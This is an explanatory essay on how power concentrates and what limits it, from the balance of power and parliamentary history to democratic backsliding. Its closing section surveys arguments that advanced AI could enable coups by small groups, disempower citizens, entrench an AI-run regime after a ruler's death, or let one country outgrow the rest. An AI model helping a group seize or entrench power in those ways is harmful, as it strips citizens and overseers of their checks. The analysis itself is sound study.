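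Since 1945 the United Nations Charter has also forbidden states to use force against one another's territory. This is a deliberate counterweight, though a weak one, because the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. The decades since then are therefore not a clean test of whether power concentrates when nothing stops it.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Waltz expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that this was the common view until William Wohlforth challenged it in 1999. He and Stephen Brooks argue that the United States has too large a lead, and too favourable a position between two oceans, for rivals to find balancing against it worthwhile. *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009) said that their account was about to replace Waltz's as the leading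 one among American realists, who explain world politics through power.

The latest figures from the International Monetary Fund and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that allow a like-for-like comparison here are for 2024.

| Share of world total, 2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% |
| Output adjusted for local prices | 15% | 19% |
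| Military spending | 37% | 12% |

The members of NATO, which the United States leads, accounted for 55 percent of world military spending. More than thirty years after the Cold War, the strongest state still had more support than opposition among rich countries, which fits Levy and Thompson's finding about sea powers better than it fits Waltz's theory. But China's growth has given the United States a rival it can't easily coerce.

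Experts disagree about whether one power still dominates. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2023 that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar. A reply on the Cato Institute's site accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that the world no longer has a single superpower. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three great powers, with Russia as the third. No country is close to absorbing the others on any of these views, though some forecasters think AI could let one country outgrow the rest.

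States have often dominated their regions throughout recorded history. *Hêgemonía*, a comparative study of civilisations, finds that hegemonies over a single neighbour, an alliance or a region have been far more frequent than hegemonies over a whole system of states. No state has dominated the entire world. But no ruler knew that all of it existed until about 1500, and governments could not move armies and orders across it within weeks until steamships, railways and telegraphs arrived in the nineteenth century. States have therefore been able to compete for control of the whole world for only about two centuries, less than the average lifespan of an ancient empire.

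## Where do limits on rulers come from, and do they last?

No authority stands above the world's states, but inside most of them the law now limits what rulers may do. It is puzzling that rulers accepted such laws, since they usually commanded the soldiers. If struggles for power regularly produce limits, the concentration of power tends to limit itself. But if limits depend on careful design, a country that designs them badly or too late may end up with none.

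### Setting ambition against ambition

The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people with power tend to abuse it, so one power has to be able to stop another. He wanted different people to make the laws, carry them out and judge cases, and thought England came close to this. England was an odd example, because ministers sat in Parliament and the Crown won over other members with paid posts. The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in 1867 that the English system worked because the government and legislature were almost fused.

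James Madison, who did much to shape the United States Constitution, thought that dividing power on paper would not keep it divided. In *Federalist 51* (1788) he argued that the members of each branch need both the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president can veto laws, Congress controls spending, and judges keep their posts and salaries whatever they decide. Senators who let a president take over the Senate's powers make their own jobs less important, so even selfish senators should defend the Senate. Madison also counted on a limit that nobody designed, the variety of interests in a large country, which he thought would seldom let a majority unite to oppress everyone else.

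Political parties disrupt this plan. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians are mostly loyal to their party rather than their branch, so Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls it. Recent scores in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) fit this view. They come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. In 2025, when the president's party controlled both houses, the American score for the legislature's limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for limits from the courts, where judges serve for life, fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

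### Do strong sellers create strong buyers?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that some counterweights to power arise without anyone designing them. He thought a dominant firm's profits give the people it exploits a reason to organise and something to win, and he called the result "countervailing power". For example, the retailer Sears, Roebuck was big enough to buy tyres far more cheaply than small dealers could, and some of the strongest American unions bargained with the giant steel and car companies.

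George Stigler, another economist, objected in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954) that Galbraith had not explained why two strong sides would pass their gains on to anyone else. Suppose an appliance costs $20 to make and a manufacturer without competitors earns the most by charging $60. If a chain becomes the only retailer and forces the manufacturer to sell at $20, the chain will still charge customers $60. The profit moves from one big company to another, and customers gain only if the chain has competitors. Stigler also pointed out that unions were strong in coal mining and building, where employers were often small.

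Galbraith accepted that weak groups often need the government's help to organise. The Wagner Act of 1935 obliged American employers to bargain with unions, so some of the unions' strength came from a deliberate government effort to counter employers' power. The act left out farm labourers, who were among the country's poorest workers and had little political influence, so countervailing power seems to arise most easily among groups that already have some power.

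### Why rulers accepted parliaments and voters

The political scientist David Stasavage traces early assemblies to rulers' need for money. Suppose a district can pay the king 40 units of tax after a good harvest and 20 after a bad one, and the king can't tell which it has had. If he always demands 40, people hide their grain or leave after a bad harvest. If he always demands 20, he collects only half of what he could in good years. An assembly of local people knows how the harvest went and can agree to pay 40 when it was good, but it will want something in return, such as a say in how the king spends the money. A king with enough officials to inspect the fields doesn't need to bargain.

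In *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), Ali Ahmed and Stasavage used a standard sample of societies that anthropologists have described. They found that rulers were more likely to govern with a council where the quality of farmland varied more from place to place, which makes harvests harder to estimate, and less likely to where they had a bureaucracy. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to see why uneven soil would lead to councils except through something like taxation. In earlier work, Stasavage found that European assemblies met more often and had more control over taxes in small states, where delegates could travel to meetings easily.

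Taxes explain why kings consulted people with property, but not why parliaments of the rich later gave votes to the poor. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich feared revolution and could not credibly promise to keep making concessions. Suppose workers would gain 3 units a year from a revolt but can threaten one only in a crisis, and the elite can pay them at most 10 units in a year. The elite stops paying when the danger passes, so if a crisis comes once every ten years, workers get up to 10 units a decade from concessions but would get 30 from a revolt. To prevent the revolt, the elite has to give them something lasting, such as the vote. If a crisis comes every other year, workers can get up to 50 units a decade from concessions, and the elite can keep the vote to itself.

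The model therefore predicts that groups who can threaten the elite all the time get fewer lasting rights. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), by Paul Castañeda Dower and three co-authors, found this pattern in Russia. When the tsar created local councils in 1864, peasants received less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often. The finding strongly supports the model because few other theories predict it.

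Ben Ansell and David Samuels put less weight on the poor. They argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that groups who had grown rich without political rights, such as merchants and manufacturers, wanted protection from a state that the old elite controlled. Early industrial growth enriches such groups, so democracy should be more likely when income inequality is rising. It should be less likely where a few families own most of the land. Ansell and Samuels found both patterns in data going back to the nineteenth century, though income inequality figures that far back are sparse.

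All these theories assume that rulers chose to share power. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers who were trying to keep power made a mistake, such as calling an election or starting a war that they lost. But a mistake brings down a ruler only if someone else is strong enough to take advantage of it.

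### England from 1688 to the reform acts

England's Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s. In 1688 several leading politicians invited the Dutch ruler William of Orange to invade, and James II fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Earlier kings had accepted limits and then evaded them. This time Parliament granted some taxes for only a few years at a time, and William had to keep returning to it for money to fight a long war against France. Parliament has met every year since. In France, where the Crown had found other revenue, the equivalent assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

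Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that limits on the Crown made it a safer borrower. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and interest on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1739. David Stasavage objected in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that the constitution alone can't explain this. Borrowing was cheaper when the Whigs controlled Parliament, and many lenders were Whigs, so lenders seem to have trusted the law more when their allies could enforce it.

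The Parliament that limited the king represented very few people. In 1831 about 500,000 men could vote. Manchester had no member of its own, while the almost deserted Old Sarum elected two. Farm labourers had rioted across southern England in 1830. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places close to these riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

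When the House of Lords rejected the reform bill in October 1831, crowds rioted in Bristol and Nottingham. The following May, the Duke of Wellington, who opposed the bill, tried to form a government. Reformers urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold, which drained the Bank of England's reserves. Wellington gave up, the king agreed to appoint, if necessary, enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Lords let the bill through.

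The act added about 300,000 voters, most of them middle-class. Workers had done much of the rioting but got almost nothing. Between 1839 and 1848, Parliament rejected three mass petitions from the Chartists, who demanded votes for all men. This pattern fits Ansell and Samuels's account better than Acemoglu and Robinson's. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave the vote to many urban workers, partly because of a huge demonstration in Hyde Park and partly to outdo the Liberals, but they lost the next election. After another act in 1884, about 60 percent of men could vote.

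Each explanation fits a different stage, so England can't show which is right in general. But the people who gained power usually had something the rulers needed or feared. Parliament controlled taxes in 1689, the middle classes could start a run on the Bank of England in 1832, and workers could hold mass protests in Hyde Park in 1866.

### How long do rulers last without such limits?

A ruler who faces no parliament or court still depends on generals, ministers and guards. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik recorded how 303 dictators lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

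| How the dictator lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders, usually in a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders therefore limit dictators far more often than crowds do. But the risk of a coup falls for dictators who survive the early years, because they replace rivals with loyal people. Removing a dictator also often leaves power as concentrated as before. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime. More than half of those endings produced another autocracy, so fewer than one in four leadership changes led to democracy.

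Succession is especially dangerous for rulers. Supporters have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing ruler who has no heir, because he can't reward them after his death. But an heir can seize power early. A brother of 50 has more reason to do so than a son of 20, who can expect to outlive a king of 55. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 for *Delivering Stability* (2014). Where the eldest son inherited the throne, nobles and relatives deposed fewer kings. By 1801, every surviving European monarchy had adopted this rule.

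Fixed succession stops a king from choosing his heir, but it makes power last longer. Sharing power may have a similar effect. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found that Western European rulers came to stay in power longer than rulers in the Islamic world. They suggest that European kings had to bargain with the barons who supplied their soldiers, while many Muslim rulers relied on slave soldiers from abroad, who could turn on them. A ruler can thus have good reasons to accept limits, which may keep the same family on the throne.

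### How elected leaders remove limits by law

Most leaders who dismantle democracies today have won elections. They usually keep courts and parliaments but use their legal powers to decide who runs them. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) describe how leaders put loyalists into key posts, pass laws that weaken critics, and sometimes break the rules.

Hungary is the best-known case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Enlarging a court is a quick way to control it. If 3 of 11 judges support the government, adding four supporters makes it 7 of 15, and replacing one retiring opponent can then provide a majority. Fidesz also filled the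 media regulator with its own candidates and changed the electoral law. In 2014 it kept two-thirds of the seats with 45 percent of the vote.

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) moved as quickly after winning in 2015. It refused to recognise judges whom the outgoing majority had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal and installed its own. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and dozens of journalists lost their jobs over the following months. El Salvador's constitution banned presidents from immediate re-election, but after President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the top judges, he won a second term in 2024. The legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025.

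These methods are common. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Governments had increased censorship of the media in 32 of them and repression of civic organisations in 30. Election authorities had become less independent in 25, and legislatures less likely to investigate the government in 20. Each legal change can look small and technical, so opponents find it hard to agree on when a leader has crossed a line. This matters because, in Weingast's model of two groups facing a ruler, neither group resists unless it expects the other to.

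### Is democracy in decline?

By V-Dem's measure, 12 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2005 and 27 were becoming more democratic. In 2025, 44 were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Of those 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of the 28 were no longer democracies by 2025.

The size of the decline depends on how it is measured. V-Dem's score for the average country has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the score has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level, because scores have fallen in India and several other large countries. Kaufman (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Treisman that the share of countries that are democracies was near its all-time high, although the share that are liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and civil rights, had fallen from 24 to 19 percent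 since 2010.

Some researchers doubt that democracy is declining globally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked at indicators that depend less on experts' opinions, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders may be using subtler tactics that the indicators miss. V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism and found none, and that supposedly objective indicators also involve hidden judgements.

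Both sides could be partly right. Hungary held regular elections under Orbán, so many objective indicators would have recorded little change while its courts and press lost their independence. In many small countries, little may have changed, and counting every country equally gives each of them as much weight as India. The sceptics' evidence against a worldwide collapse is stronger than their evidence against serious decline in particular countries.

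### How often do democracies recover?

Limits on rulers often come back after they fail. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48 percent of episodes of growing autocracy between 1900 and 2022 were reversed within about five years of ending, as were 70 percent of those in the last 30 years. In most of these reversals, the country regained or exceeded its earlier democracy score. Nord (2025) updated the long-run figure to 52 percent.

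However, Bianchi and colleagues point out that 36 of 68 such recoveries began and ended in non-democratic regimes. Declining democracies do worse at first. V-Dem reports that since 1994, 41 of the 49 democracies that began to decline and whose outcome is known broke down. But about half of the democracies that break down recover soon afterwards. Strong courts, fair elections and a united opposition make recovery more likely, while legislatures can do little once a decline has begun.

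Recoveries also tend not to last. According to Bianchi and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of the countries that returned to democracy since 1994 failed to keep their new level of democracy for five years. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped being democratic by the sixth year. The article's totals don't quite match its percentages, but both show that few recoveries lasted. Judges and officials from the old regime can block reform, as they have in Poland since PiS lost power in 2023. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had imprisoned him, won the presidency in 2021 and has since restricted opposition parties.

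Unlimited rule is unstable too. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, note that the vast majority of countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have stayed democratic, and attribute this partly to how hard it is to consolidate autocracy. V-Dem, by contrast, concluded in January 2025 that a democracy's recovery becomes nearly impossible once its decline has lasted ten years.

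Hungary will test that conclusion. On 12 April 2026, after 16 years in power, Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. The electoral system that had given Fidesz two-thirds of the seats now did the same for Tisza. According to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), a party needs 133 seats to change the constitution and around 60 laws that regulate key state institutions. With 120 seats, Magyar would have governed alongside Orbán's appointees. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) notes that Orbán had used such a majority to consolidate power, so Magyar could use his to restore the old limits or to escape them.

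### Who can still enforce the limits?

How much a leader can do legally depends partly on how many others have to agree. The table gives the share of seats in the lower or only house that the leader's party, or in Mexico its alliance, won at the start of its push against the courts or the press.

| Country and election | Share of seats | V-Dem's classification in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010 | 68% | Electoral autocracy |
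| El Salvador, 2021 | 67% | Electoral autocracy |
| Mexico, 2024 | 73% | Electoral autocracy |
| India, 2014 | 52% | Electoral autocracy |
| Poland, 2015 | 51% | Electoral democracy |

An electoral autocracy holds elections with several parties, but without enough freedom or fairness to count as a democracy. In the first three countries, the ruling side could change the constitution or replace top judges without the opposition's votes. In Poland, PiS could not amend the constitution, and it lost power to a coalition after eight years. India shows that a country can become an electoral autocracy without the ruling side holding a two-thirds majority, largely through pressure on journalists and civic groups. Because these five cases were hand-picked, they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it.

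Legal powers also do little to limit a ruler who doesn't need the people who hold them. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament among the Gulf monarchies, but the emir dissolved and suspended it in 2024. Oil provides most of the Kuwaiti state's income, so the parliament had no taxes to withhold. William III could not have done the same in the 1690s, because he needed Parliament's money to pay his army. Limits on rulers last where several groups control something the ruler needs, such as taxes, soldiers, credit or votes, and can act together to withhold it.

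## Would advanced AI weaken the limits on concentration?

Medieval kings shared power with barons and parliaments because they needed soldiers and money. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people. AI cannot do all that work yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that their research group, Epoch AI, tested whether six AI models could replace its staff by giving them 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles. The group concluded that they could not yet do so. Most arguments about AI and the concentration of power are therefore forecasts. But researchers can already measure how quickly rivals catch up with the leading AI companies, and who owns the chips.

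### Fewer people who can refuse

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that leaders of such undertakings have to convince their workers that the goal is at least acceptable, which they wouldn't have to do with AI workers.

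Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. If the order needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 percent. Real people influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much protection comes from needing many people's help. This protection is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which argues that AI could let a small group seize a government without the broad cooperation that such attempts have needed.

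Replacing soldiers with AI would weaken an unplanned limit on power, the need for large armies to cooperate with their generals. Bahrain's rulers have already shown that foreign soldiers can replace unreliable local ones. Still, 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that controlling one government does not mean controlling every important decision. AI systems could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. If developers trained military and administrative systems to obey the law rather than an individual, many of them might refuse the same illegal order. The outcome depends on who instructs these systems and who can check the instructions.

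Citizens could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them for work, spending, taxes and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to care about citizens, even if no law changes. Today, schools and hospitals bring in tax revenue because healthy, educated people earn more. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less financial reason to fund these services, and strikes would no longer put pressure on employers or governments.

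Oil states are the closest test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for income. Kuwait's emir could suspend parliament partly because oil funds the state. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has kept a strong parliament through half a century of oil wealth. This suggests that such income is most dangerous where the limits on rulers are already weak. Advanced AI would reduce rulers' dependence on citizens more than oil does, because it could also replace the police.

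### When capital no longer needs labour

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers. If a bakery has ten bakers and ten ovens, ten more ovens add little bread. Owners with too many ovens compete for bakers, so wages rise and the return on ovens falls. If the ovens could run themselves, the twentieth would add as much bread as the tenth, and this limit on inequality would disappear.

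Suppose all income goes to owners of capital, wealth earns 10 percent a year, and owners save half of that on average. The economy then grows by 5 percent a year. A family that saves 80 percent of its income grows richer by 8 percent a year, and its share of all wealth doubles in about 25 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that only steep taxes on capital or inheritance, coordinated between countries, are likely to prevent extreme inequality.

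Wages also let a poor family rebuild after a loss, which a poor family living on investments can't do. Without wages, wealth would follow something close to pure Gibrat growth. In the earlier example, a levy of 1 percent a year kept such growth from concentrating wealth indefinitely. So a fairly small payment could replace the limit that wages now put on concentration, but legislators would have to pass it over the opposition of owners with a growing share of the money available for lobbying.

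Even without further concentration of wealth, incomes would become more unequal. The top 1 percent of Americans held about a third of the country's wealth in 2016, roughly twice their share of income. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, the top 1 percent would receive about a third of income too.

Economists disagree about whether wages would vanish. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that wages can rise forever if there is always harder work that only humans can do, and collapse if there isn't. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), workers still earn the value of the computing power needed to do their jobs, but computing power keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. People could then be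 well paid but have hardly any economic leverage.

Economists have measured a much smaller change. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. That fall predates current AI models and isn't evidence of how far AI will replace workers.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

At present, rich countries' economies grow at fairly similar rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output, which would buy more machine workers. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with

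Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. This is the case of returns to scale in which p is 2, so doubling an economy doubles its growth rate.

Suppose a leader has 60 percent of world output and initially grows 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world trades as one bloc and initially grows 4 percent a year.

| Year | Leader's share of world output | Leader's growth rate at that moment |
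|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6% a year |
| 10 | 69% | 15% a year |
| 15 | 86% | 60% a year |
| 16 | 93% | 150% a year |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so something would have to slow growth before then. Davidson thinks output might eventually double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Under the same formula, a leader that starts with less than half of world output loses share if everyone else trades together. The United States, which produces about a quarter, would fall to 10 percent within ten years. Davidson therefore argues that the leader would first have to pass 50 percent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison favors the leader, because Britain started from a tiny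 share and produced only about 9 percent of world output in 1870, by Angus Maddison's estimates.

No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a leader whose economy doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

Copying is a much bigger obstacle. Followers can imitate what leaders have to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else "only if it makes a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop technology from spreading. The leader would have to forbid its own companies to make profitable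 sales, which would be hard for a competitive democracy. Davidson thinks it more likely that a group of allies would withhold technology from authoritarian rivals, or that a small group would withhold it from everyone else after seizing power.

Partners in such a group would have reason to fear being outgrown themselves. If 51 equal members can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. The same fear kept the rulers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 together. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could forbid its regions to break away.

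A temporary lead might still become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled solar power in space could build an economy far larger than any on Earth. It is unclear whether the first to arrive could keep others out.

Davidson thinks it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. Davidson later added that faster progress in AI software might make monthly doubling more plausible.

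### When does an early lead last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asks when a lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. The report models the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, while copying and catching up shrink the gaps in quality and use.

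If hardware isn't scarce, a lead grows when the product of the two links' strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of catching up. Suppose that catching up alone would close 20 percent of each gap a year, measured in logarithms. The threshold is then 0.2 times 0.2, or 0.04. If each link has a strength of 0.1, their product is 0.01, and a twofold lead shrinks to about 1.4 to 1 in seven years. If each has a strength of 0.3, their product is 0.09, and a twofold lead becomes fourfold in the same time. So two ordinary feedback effects can make a lead grow even though rivals are constantly copying.

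A simpler way for a lead to grow is for better AI to directly speed up the invention of still better AI, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how strong these effects will be, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger. Where capital moved quickly, income differed a hundredfold within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of all runs that reached such a gap.

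These percentages are not real-world probabilities. The parameter that sets how an AI lead changes by itself ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes the lead grow in this model, so about five-eighths of the runs were bound to diverge. The upper limit of 0.5 rests on several assumptions, including that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would survive copying by rivals. If only a tenth survived, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and only about two-fifths of runs would have a self-reinforcing lead. The model also omits alliances and most government responses.

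The simulations are more informative about timing. In Sytsma's model, once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, the follower could slow the leader's progress and its expansion of hardware. The strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. If AI does speed up its own improvement that strongly, deliberate counterweights introduced after the gap is obvious would probably be too late.

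### How quickly do rivals catch up?

One measure of diffusion is how long an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, takes to match the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison using its own index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity. The AISI result cited here comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

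| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Chinese), December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured gaps of up to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag in cybersecurity seems to have shortened. Among publicly released models, capabilities have spread much faster than the atomic bomb did, which seriously challenges predictions of a permanent lead. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the distance from the true frontier is unknown.

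Faster AI progress could also make a lag of a few months more important, even if rivals copy the leader as quickly as before. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If that length doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, closed models would handle tasks about 21 times as long.

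Buterin thinks the spread of technology now does less to disperse power, because many people can use a product while the company that makes it decides what it does, what it costs and who may have it. A factory owner who bought a steam engine in 1850 could take it apart, improve it and keep it, but a customer of a closed AI model cannot do any of these things.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it had run short of computing capacity. Releasing the model's weights would let other organisations run and modify it on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), and Moonshot couldn't take those copies back. Moonshot's reasons were at least partly commercial, so this limit on the leading companies' power wasn't designed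 as one, and it could end if Moonshot and its competitors changed their strategy. Governments could also end it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against one.

Downloading a model is different from being able to make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included everything about the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Training a leading model also takes an enormous number of chips, and those are in few hands. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

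Owning chips is also separate from controlling the best models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Each side therefore has some power over the other, as kings and barons did. There is less balance between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The American share is nearly three times the country's share of world output and twice its share of military spending. The US government therefore has legal authority over most of the chips, whoever owns them.

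### Rule after death

So far, death has always ended personal rule. 80,000 Hours argues that a government run by AI systems could follow a dictator's values permanently. It would face no strikes if machines did the work, and no foreign enemies if it already ruled the world.

Such a regime could become more stable even before its ruler died. Insiders carried out 68 percent of the removals of dictators in Milan Svolik's data. If machines replaced all those insiders and the other dangers stayed the same, removals would be about a third as frequent. Unlike a dynasty, the regime could persist with no living person in power, preserving a set of aims instead.

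Entails preserved the aims of dead Italian landowners in a similar way, but they worked only while living judges enforced them, and the French Revolution abolished the French version in 1792. An AI that enforced its own instructions would remove that weakness. It would still have to interpret a dead ruler's wishes in situations the ruler never imagined, and somebody would have to decide whether to replace the system when a better one became available. Whoever made those decisions could change the aims. No AI has kept a regime in power this way, so the possibility is supported only by argument.

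### Why power might stay dispersed

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one at least as large. If a 10 percent improvement leads to a further 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain stops at about 20 percent. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback may be weak, or that there may be a low ceiling on abilities such as persuasion. Forecasts of when AI could do all human work also vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. The survey predates the current models, so neither date is a good guide now.

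Competition at the top is easier to observe. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google, with its newest model, was closer to the lead than it had been since February. By 11 November, another Anthropic model had set a new record. With several companies this close, none can easily dictate terms, and each has a reason to sell good models cheaply. But three American companies would be an oligopoly in most industries, and they could merge, or a government could bring them under a single authority.

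Most people, including most powerful people, would lose if one group pulled far ahead, so voters, courts, journalists and rival companies have reasons to resist. Governments could also tax AI profits and share them out. The main doubt is whether these responses would come fast enough. Elections come every few years, whereas the simulated follower had to act early to have much effect. Regulation can also move power instead of dispersing it. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government supervision of AI companies might make it harder for their executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

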